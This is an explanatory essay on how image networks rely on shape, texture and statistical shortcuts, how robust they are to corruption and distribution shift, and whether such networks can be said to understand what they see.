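- Giving each whole image a single style raised the CNN's shape score by more than 30 percentage points but left its robustness to corruption about the same as after ordinary training. Robustness rose as the number of styles per image increased, up to 16.
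- Networks trained on diffused images had the highest shape scores of all, as expected, since the score itself uses diffused images. The CNN became only slightly more robust to corruption, and both architectures resisted attacks less well than after ordinary training.

These results extend Mummadi and colleagues' findings from classification to segmentation. For the CNN, variety within each image mattered more than removing familiar texture. The transformer needed less variety and was most robust to corruption with one or four styles per image.

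### Training on blurred copies

Another approach tries to promote shape by making networks less sensitive to high frequencies. Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, added a term to the training error of a ResNet-18:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \cdot \text{MSE}(a_x, a_{x'})$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification error, and $a_x$ and $a_{x'}$ are a layer's responses to its input and to a blurred copy of that input. The second term is the mean squared difference between these responses, and λ sets its weight. The researchers applied this term to the first three convolutional layers.

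| CIFAR-10 test images | Ordinary training | Training with blurred copies |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 84.8% | 84.2% |
| Blurred, average | 70.9% | 72.8% |
| Noisy, average | 51.5% | 49.6% |
| All 19 corruptions, average | 68.3% | 68.6% |

The overall gain of 0.3 percentage points is too small to mean much, especially without results from repeated training runs. The network improved on blur, which its training imitated, and got worse on noise. Ranabhat and colleagues did not measure shape bias, so the experiment does not show that the network used shape more. Gavrikov and Keuper's results give a reason for caution, because their network trained on Stylized-ImageNet was far more shape-biased than the ordinary one but kept less of its accuracy when only low frequencies remained.

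### When shape is the wrong cue

Training a network to rely more on shape can harm its performance when surface detail helps to define the class. A doctor diagnosing a skin lesion, for example, may consider colour and pattern as well as outline. Lucieri, Schmeisser and colleagues argue in *Revisiting the Shape-Bias of Deep Learning for Dermoscopic Skin Lesion Classification* (2022) that classifying these lesions depends on complex combinations of features. They could decode individual features from their networks, but the networks' classifications relied on the combinations. Burgert and colleagues cite such work to warn that a bias towards shape may be counterproductive in medical imaging.

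The drop in performance can also vary greatly between classes within a dataset. When Hamscher and colleagues restyled the training images of PASCAL Context, the IoU on ordinary photographs fell by about 20 percentage points for aeroplanes, boats and sheep, but by less than three for bicycles and dining tables. They found no common theme among the classes with the largest drops. Reliance on texture could explain the result for sheep, whose fleece is plainly useful for recognising them, but it explains the result for aeroplanes less well.

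### Cause or by-product?

Experiments that change how networks are trained are better evidence about causes than the correlations are, and they count against a simple causal link between shape preference and robustness. Training on edge maps, diffused images or single-style street scenes strengthened a CNN's preference for shape but made it little or no more robust to corruption. Training on stylised edge maps blended with photographs improved robustness more than training on stylised photographs did, but produced a weaker preference for shape. The best explanation is therefore that training on varied images improves robustness and often strengthens the preference for shape as a by-product.

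Being able to use several cues seems to matter more than preferring one, at least in classifiers. Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate of their 32 ResNet-50s tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture. That result concerns ordinary photographs, but it is consistent with the robustness scores of Heinert and colleagues and with the success of training on ordinary and stylised photographs together. The evidence is weaker for segmentation, where performance on texture alone did not improve predictions of robustness.

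Shape bias can even rise as a network gets worse. Kim and colleagues gradually reduced the precision of the numbers stored in several ResNets from 32 bits to 2. Accuracy and sensitivity to both shape and texture fell, but shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose.

These results don't rule out a benefit from global shape, because the training methods may not have taught networks to use it. Training on stylised images, for example, hardly improved scores on Doshi and colleagues' visual anagrams. A proper test would compare the robustness of two similar CNNs trained on equally varied images, only one of which does well on the anagrams.

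## How do statistical cues make image networks unreliable in use?

Networks fail on clear photographs as well as noisy or blurred ones, for example when the camera moves to a new site or an object has an unusual background. Geirhos and colleagues explain many of these failures as shortcut learning, in which the network relies on a cue, such as the grass around a cow, that is missing or misleading in the new images.

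Because an ordinary test set is a random sample from the same collection as the training images, it does not reveal a network's reliance on statistical cues. The failure appears only after a distribution shift, when the network is given images from a different source. Geirhos and colleagues point out that such a network does generalise, but in an unintended direction. For example, a network that has learned to detect grass instead of the intended object will still detect grass in new meadows.

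### Animals in unfamiliar places

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) show that a commercial image tagger labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for a cow on a beach. These examples are hand-picked, but the paper also reports a controlled experiment with camera traps, which take pictures when an animal's heat or movement triggers them. The cameras stay in one place, so the background at each location hardly changes.

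The experiment used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes such as coyote and bird. Beery and colleagues trained a CNN, Inception-v3, on images from ten locations, then tested it on images taken there on other days and at nine new locations in the same region.

| Input | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
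| Crop around the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The overall mix of species was similar at familiar and new locations, so it probably does not explain the higher error rate at new ones. Cropping removed most of the background and cut the gap from 22 to 11 percentage points, but the error rate still more than doubled at new locations. The network therefore depended on something specific to each location, though the experiment does not show what. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle differ between locations and also affect the cropped images. The network may also have recognised locations from their backgrounds and used them to guess the animal, since each camera recorded its own mix of species.

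When a network is used in a new region, the images include species that were not in its training data. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, propose using a general animal detector and then training a classifier on a smaller set of labelled images. *WildIng* (2026) presents a model designed to handle geographical shifts and evaluates it on images from the African savanna and the American Southwest.

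### Backgrounds swapped behind objects

Researchers can isolate the effect of a background by cutting out an object and pasting it into another photograph. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this with ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle. They compared networks' accuracy when objects were pasted onto backgrounds from their own class and from a random class. Both sets contain the same kinds of cutting and pasting errors, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of the background's class.

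The table shows the results for two ResNet-50s, one trained on all of ImageNet and one trained only on images from the nine classes. Random guessing would give 11% accuracy.

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
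| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Changing the background's class lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points for the ImageNet network and by 14 points for the other network. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the other network depended more on backgrounds. Measured against its accuracy on the original photographs, the ImageNet network would have appeared to lose 20 points, but most of that loss occurs even when the new background comes from the right class.

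Networks do much worse with the most misleading backgrounds than they do on average. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network name the background's class instead of the object's. Because this figure comes from a search for the most misleading background, it does not measure how often such errors occur in use.

Training on objects with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such images by 17 points but lowered it on ordinary photographs. Backgrounds carry information about the class when objects appear in their usual settings, so a network that ignores backgrounds loses some accuracy there.

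### Recognising the hospital

In medical images, the misleading cue can be where the image was taken. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. They trained CNNs on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, and held out images from Indiana University's network for testing. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images but only 1.2% of the NIH's.

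Their measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without. Guessing gives 0.5. A rule that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image a higher score than every NIH image already does well. For a rule with only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of two shares: the pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai (91.5%) and the other images that come from the NIH (79.9%). This gives

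$$\text{AUC} = \frac{0.915 + 0.799}{2} \approx 0.857$$

On their test images, Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

A CNN trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on pooled test images from both hospitals, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. Its AUC on images from Indiana was 0.815, so it ranked patients there about as well as it ranked patients within either training hospital. The pooled AUC was misleadingly high because telling the hospitals apart also raised it.

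The network still did much better than chance within each hospital, so Geirhos and colleagues seem to go too far when they describe such a network as succeeding "without learning much about pneumonia at all".

Zech and colleagues trained another CNN to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken. It was right for more than 99.9% of the images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Metal markers that show the patient's left or right side were a strong clue, but most other regions of the image were also enough to identify the hospital. This does not prove that a CNN trained to detect pneumonia uses that information.

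In a further experiment, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
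| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks scored higher at the two training hospitals when the hospital where an X-ray was taken better predicted the diagnosis, which is good evidence that they used the hospital as a cue. The drop in their scores on Indiana's X-rays is less certain, because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.

### Markers and shoulders in COVID-19 X-rays

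Early COVID-19 detectors had an extreme version of this problem. Their developers often took all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained CNNs on data collected this way, and the networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

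DeGrave and colleagues then altered individual cues. Swapping the left–right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray raised the predicted log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and lowered them by 5.63 for the positive image. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image raised the log odds by 6.57. All three effects were significantly larger than those of moving random patches of the same size. These results come from individual images, so they show that the cues can change the network's answer but not how often they do.

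DeGrave and colleagues attribute a minority of the networks' performance to real signs of disease, and maps of the regions that influenced the networks sometimes highlighted the lungs. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the research took place, therefore overstated the evidence when it wrote that the models ignored clinically significant signs.

Performance can also change within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a COVID-19 classifier had an AUC of 0.76 on X-rays collected up to February 2021 and 0.67 on a second set that ran until January 2022. The patients and the disease may also have changed, so the drop alone does not show that the classifier relied on a shortcut.

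### Segmentation under damage and attack

For segmentation, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) reports tests of 76 trained networks under 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, snow and fog, and three adversarial attacks. It summarises each network's results on corrupted images by the worst one:

$$\text{GAM}_s = \min_c \; \text{mIoU}(c, s)$$

where *c* is the type of corruption and *s* its severity. Suppose a network has an mIoU of 60 under 14 corruptions and 10 under the last. Its average is about 57, but its GAM is 10.

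Every network lost a lot of accuracy on corrupted images, even InternImage, the most robust of them. The ordinary DeepLabV3+ that Hamscher and colleagues tested kept only 27% of its mIoU on corrupted street scenes.

Attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255 reduced almost all the networks to an mIoU near zero. One CNN, a PSPNet, fell from 76.9 to 0.13 under the strongest of three attacks. A PSPNet trained with a form of adversarial training scored 76.0 on ordinary images and 23.0 under the same attack. These attacks require full access to the network, so the results measure worst-case rather than everyday reliability.

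Newer networks are more accurate on ordinary images, but their robustness has not improved at the same rate. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* concludes that transformers are significantly more robust to image corruption than CNNs. But it counts InternImage as a transformer, and InternImage's main operation is a form of convolution. Good robustness therefore does not seem to require an attention mechanism.

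Accuracy on ordinary images only partly predicts robustness. More accurate networks also tended to do better on corrupted images, but the paper calls this correlation strong in its summary and more modest in its detailed discussion. The paper also compares raw mIoU, so a network that starts with a higher score can stay ahead even if it loses a larger share of that score.

The networks' average scores on synthetic corruptions correlated strongly with their scores on real street scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. The paper concludes that synthetic corruptions can replace collecting such photographs. Synthetic corruptions may be good enough for choosing between networks, but a correlation does not show how far a given network's accuracy will fall in real fog. They also leave the scene itself unchanged, so they cannot reveal a reliance on context, such as using cars to tell road from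 sidewalk.

### Objects without a label

A street-scene network may have no class for a mattress or a deer, but it still has to give every pixel one of its labels, sometimes with high confidence. This can happen because the softmax function depends only on the differences between the class scores. Scores of 16, 10 and 10 give the first class a probability of 99.5%, and so do scores of 2, −4 and −4, even though the evidence for every class is much weaker in the second case.

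Early methods for flagging unknown objects treated a network's low confidence as a warning. This often fails because, as *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) explains, networks tend to be overconfident even about objects that were not in their training data. The paper introduced a test with 100 photographs in which people had marked every pixel of the unfamiliar objects. Ordinary benchmarks can miss the problem. Cityscapes, for example, excludes pixels marked "void" from its scores.

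Methods designed to segment unknown objects on the road have improved. *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports marked gains over earlier methods, and *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses CLIP, which is not limited to a fixed list of classes. But *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) still describes segmentation models as struggling with unknown objects.

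The benchmarks may also be too easy. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) notes that one widely used benchmark contains only nine types of unusual object, all on German streets, and that others use synthetic objects. It proposes a benchmark with more varied objects, weather and driving scenes.

A network that flags unknown objects must also label everything else correctly. *DriveOSS* (2026) tested both abilities together on laser scans of roads, which some of the models combined with camera images. It found substantial gaps between accuracy on known classes, the ability to rank unknown objects as more unusual than known ones, and performance on the combined task, so a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on the others.

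### Testing a network before relying on it

Anyone who relies on an image network can start by testing a simple baseline that uses only the suspected shortcut. If knowing the hospital is enough to reach an AUC of 0.861, a score of 0.931 on pooled data is much less impressive than it looks.

The next step is to change one cue at a time while controlling for the damage caused by editing. Xiao and colleagues used backgrounds from the object's own class as a control, and DeGrave and colleagues used random patches. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on black, white and noisy backgrounds, which helps show whether a result depends on a particular one.

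Test images should also come from places that supplied no training images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend tests with a clear distribution shift, a well-defined right answer and enough difficulty that most current models perform poorly. Difficulty makes sense as a requirement for a research benchmark, but a hospital needs to test the conditions it expects, whether or not they are difficult.

Adding more sites to the training data does not necessarily help. In the pneumonia study, pooling two hospitals created the shortcut because their disease rates differed so much. Balancing the rates removed both the inflated score and the performance gap between the training hospitals and Indiana.

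Results for each group are more informative than an overall average. If 950 of 1,000 cows stand on grass, a network that detects only grass finds 95% of the cows overall but none of the 50 that stand elsewhere. Reporting the worst group's score would expose this failure if someone has identified the relevant groups and each contains enough images for a precise estimate. The Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, and the AUC of 0.815 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885.

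The relevant groups are not always obvious. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and a CNN could tell the two departments' images apart without error. Zech and colleagues discovered the difference only when they looked through the images.

Good results at new hospitals do not rule out a shortcut, because the same shortcut may work there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that CNNs could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that detects the tube could score well at every hospital and still miss the condition in emergency patients who have not yet been treated.

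## Can a network that learns from statistics be said to understand what it sees?

The answer depends on what counts as understanding. When a network fails on another hospital's X-rays, the failure alone doesn't show whether it lacks accuracy, the right reasons or any grasp of what a lung is. The table separates three standards, using chairs as the example.

| Standard | What it requires for chairs | Evidence that bears on it |
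|---|---|---|
| Reliable discrimination | Telling chairs from other things | Accuracy on new images, including images from new sources |
| Stable use of defining properties | Relying on what makes something a chair, whatever its colour, pose or surroundings | Tests that remove cues or put them in conflict, and changes to the network's internal activity |
| Knowledge of what objects are and do | Knowing that a chair holds a person up, and what happens if a leg breaks | Tests of parts, relations and three-dimensional form, and predictions of what an object will do |

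A network could tell chairs from tables in every photograph without understanding anything about sitting. But learning from statistics doesn't by itself prevent a network from meeting any of the three standards. Empiricist philosophers such as John Locke thought that people, too, form their general ideas from particular experiences.

### Abstraction as tolerance of variation

Locke had trouble explaining how the mind forms general ideas. The general idea of a triangle, for example, has to cover both equilateral and right-angled triangles, although no single triangle can be both. *Empiricism without Magic* (Buckner, 2018) argues that CNNs show how a system can form such an idea by learning to tolerate "nuisance variation", meaning differences in position, size or pose that do not affect an object's class.

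An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. When the features are raw pixels, a cat seen from the front may lie closer to a dog seen from the front than to the same cat seen from behind. Each layer of the network moves the points, as filters detect features and pooling makes their exact positions matter less. After many layers, the views of cats lie close together and a simple boundary separates them from the dogs. On this account, the general idea of a triangle is a region of the space rather than a mental picture with contradictory properties.

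Buckner defines abstraction as a matter of degree. For a given set of classification tasks, one representation is more abstract than another if it better tolerates nuisance variation. The network can still keep information about that variation, and Buckner cites evidence that pose and position are easiest to read from the deepest layers.

Buckner does not claim that CNNs have general intelligence, or that they have concepts in the sense that requires shared, objective standards of correctness. He also leaves open whether a CNN could discover highly abstract properties, such as the number of items in a set, without additional components.

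His definition describes what a network can tolerate better than it describes what the network responds to. A BagNet tolerates any rearrangement of distant parts and loses fairly little accuracy on ImageNet as a result. By this definition its class scores are quite abstract, yet it could give five loose wheels a higher "bicycle" score than a bicycle. Tolerance of nuisance variation helps to explain reliable discrimination, but stable use of defining properties also requires the network to respond when one of those properties changes.

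### Good predictions from the wrong mechanism

Some neuroscientists credit networks with humanlike vision partly because activity in the networks predicts activity in the brain. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) object in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that good prediction does not imply a shared mechanism. A digital clock predicts the reading of a mechanical clock perfectly, even though the two work differently.

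One experiment deliberately trained a network to match a brain's responses while relying on different image features. A common way to compare the two is to measure how differently a network responds to each pair of images, do the same for a brain, and correlate the two sets of differences. The experimenters trained a network on photographs in which the position of a small patch of pixels indicated the class. They placed the patches close together for classes that produced similar responses in a monkey's visual cortex. The network then matched the monkey's brain about as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did, although it had learned to classify images by their patches.

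Bowers and colleagues want controlled experiments that change one property at a time. In one they cite, people and networks learned to recognise figures made of connected lines. The experimenters then moved one line from above its neighbour to below it. People rarely mistook the new figure for the old one, but networks did, even after explicit training on such relations. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) still presents such failures as a sign that networks track parts that suffice for prediction.

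Others draw different conclusions from the failures. Linsley and Serre (2023) call for better data and learning algorithms in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend deep networks as a general framework for psychology that can still accommodate individual findings. Buckner had already accepted that networks and brains differ in detail, and claims only that they share a generic kind of mechanism, which alternates between detecting features and tolerating variation.

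Much of this dispute concerns whether CNNs are good models of human vision, a separate question from whether their representations are semantic. Bowers and colleagues criticize networks for not reproducing certain effects of crowding, in which nearby shapes make a target harder or easier for people to see. A network that doesn't show these effects could still represent chairs well. The failure with the connected lines matters more, because relations between parts help to define many objects. A mug and a bucket, for example, can both consist of a cylinder and a curved handle, but the mug's handle is on the side and the bucket's goes over the top.

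### Failures that come from the test

A wrong answer may also reflect the test. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies' clumsiness, for example, hides what they know about gravity. They drop their toys as if they knew nothing about it, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface.

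Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people the limitations of machines, and fitting the task to each. One of his examples is a seemingly basic difference in how people and networks recognise objects. People's accuracy collapses once an image patch shrinks below a critical size, whereas networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches. The experimenters had chosen those patches by testing people. When other researchers chose patches by testing networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed in the same way.

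He applies the same reasoning to texture bias, where the argument is weaker. Training on stylised images biases a CNN towards shape, which he takes to show that CNNs could have used shape all along. But retraining changes the weights, so it shows what the architecture can learn, not what the original network had learned. The probes of Hermann and colleagues are better evidence of hidden competence. They recovered shape from networks that classified images mostly by texture, though this shows only that the information was present.

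### Guessing what a network will answer

Some adversarial images look like meaningless patterns to people, while a network confidently labels them "bagel" or "pinwheel". In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked whether people would give the same answers if they had to choose from a list, as the network does. They used 48 patterns designed to fool AlexNet and recruited about 200 people for each experiment.

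| Choice offered | Participants who agreed with the network more often than chance | Images with agreement above chance |
|---|---|---|
| The network's label or a random one | 98% | 94% |
| The network's first or second choice | 91% | 71% |
| All 48 labels, guessing the network's answer | 88% | 79% |
| All 48 labels, naming the image themselves | 90% | 81% |

Zhou and Firestone conclude that people and networks use some of the same features to link an image to a label. They also point out that people can say a cloud looks *like* a dog without looking *to be* a dog. A standard classifier cannot express the difference, because it has to pick the best label available.

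*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalyses the data and argues that the agreement is weak. An earlier conference version, *Humans Cannot Decipher Adversarial Images* (2019), reports that agreement can range from well below to well above chance, depending on choices such as which labels people see.

The percentages in the table make the agreement look stronger than it is, because they count how many people beat chance, not by how much. With 48 labels, a person who clicks at random will match the network on one image on average, and about a quarter of people clicking at random would beat that by matching on two or more. In the simplest experiment, where chance was 50%, average agreement was 74%. Still, the scoring does not explain all of the agreement. For 63% of the images, the network's label was among the five that people chose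 most often from the list of 48, compared with 10% expected by chance.

When people and a network choose the same label for an image, their agreement is little evidence for or against understanding. Both may choose "bagel" for a golden ring because of its colour and curve, without recognising a bagel. The agreement does show that a bizarre answer can have an ordinary cause when "none of these" is not an option.

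### Error, artefact or knowledge

People cannot guess a network's answer to every adversarial image. One network labels a famous picture of a panda "gibbon" after tiny changes to its pixels, and Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in it. The patterns that such changes alter, called non-robust features, can nevertheless predict the labels of new photographs. In 2020 Buckner asked whether these patterns are errors, artefacts or knowledge that people lack.

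If a change to an image fools one network but not others trained on the same data, it probably exploits an error in that network. A pattern that many networks learn, but that stops predicting the label when the camera or image collection changes, is an artefact of how the data was gathered. If a pattern still predicts the label across cameras, places and collections, and disappears when the object does, there is good reason to think it is a real property of the object that people have overlooked.

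A feature that people cannot see can still be meaningful. Many flowers have ultraviolet markings that bees see and people do not, and these markings are as much a part of the flower as its petals. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner warns against a related bias he calls "anthropofabulation", which is judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. People also use background and context, and they make mistakes too.

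However, a real property of cats need not define them. An invisible pattern in their fur, like the fur itself, would also be found on a rug made of cat fur.

### Symmetry, counting and sameness

Some visual concepts have exact definitions, so researchers can check whether a network has learned the rule that defines them. In *How intelligent are convolutional neural networks?*, Yan and Zhou (2017) trained an Inception-v3 network, pretrained on ImageNet, to answer yes-or-no questions about simple drawn shapes, where guessing would be right half the time. They then changed the shapes or their sizes in ways that make no difference to the rule.

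| Question | Images like the training set | New shapes | Larger shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there exactly three objects? (trained on discs) | 99.98% | 95.6% | 62.5% |
| Are there exactly three objects? (trained on discs, squares and triangles) | 99.98% | 99.95% | 88.6% |
| Are all the objects the same shape? | 99.98% | 73.7% | 86.6%, or 56.7% for the largest |
| Is every object symmetric? | 98.4% | 56.6% | 97.5% |

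An observer who understood "exactly three" would not need to relearn it for bigger discs. The results for sameness of shape suggest that the problem goes deeper than unfamiliar sizes. When Yan and Zhou trained a network on both small and large shapes, it was right about only 73% of images with sizes in between.

The results on whole-image symmetry are weaker evidence against semantic learning than Yan and Zhou suggest. After training on 8,000 images, the network scored 99.9% on similar ones but 81.3% on images with small edits that created or removed symmetry. After training on 40,000 images, including many with such edits, it made no errors on 8,000 new images composed of unfamiliar shapes. On the hardest edited images it still missed some fine asymmetries, but people working quickly also missed subtle ones. Yan and Zhou infer a lack of semantic learning mainly because people need far fewer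 examples. Of 15 people, 13 passed every test after seeing between 24 and 300.

That comparison is not fair in Firestone's sense, because the participants already knew what symmetry was and only had to work out that it was the rule. Yan and Zhou themselves suggest that human sensitivity to symmetry may be innate. The speed of human learning is better evidence about what people bring to the task than about what the network learned.

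Later work has concentrated on whether networks can tell if two shapes are the same or different. Firestone regards this as a difference between people and networks that survives fair testing. In a 2018 study, nine CNNs scored at or near chance on such problems, and the best network failed to learn one problem from a million examples, though people solve it after six. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, argue that visual reasoning tasks may not need feedback connections, which standard CNNs lack. Bowers and colleagues reply that the successful networks were tested only on images very similar to their training images. Puebla and Bowers used nine visually different sets of shapes and found that networks trained on eight could still fail on the ninth.

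So networks have less difficulty fitting a relation than learning it independently of the shapes used to show it. This difficulty may not be permanent, since the recurrent networks of Villalobos and colleagues learned a general rule for "inside" when their training allowed fewer shortcuts.

### Knowing what a chair is for

A network could learn to count objects and tell whether they are the same without knowing what any of them does. To know that a chair can hold a person up, it would need some representation of the chair's solid form, since a chair painted on a wall can't hold anyone.

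Bowers and colleagues describe an experiment that tested for such a representation in networks trained on ImageNet. People find it easier to tell apart two drawings that look like solid objects at different angles than two flat patterns that differ by the same feature. The networks' activity differed no more for the solid-looking pair than for the flat one. The same study found no sign that the networks represented depth, or one object hiding part of another. This evidence is indirect because the study measured distances between patterns of activity, not performance on a task.

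Ordinary classification cannot supply better evidence, since a classifier outputs only a label. A more direct test would show a network a chair with a missing leg, a sturdy crate and a cardboard model of a chair, and ask which would bear a person's weight. To pass the test with objects unlike those in its training, the network would have to reject the broken chair and the cardboard model despite the label "chair".
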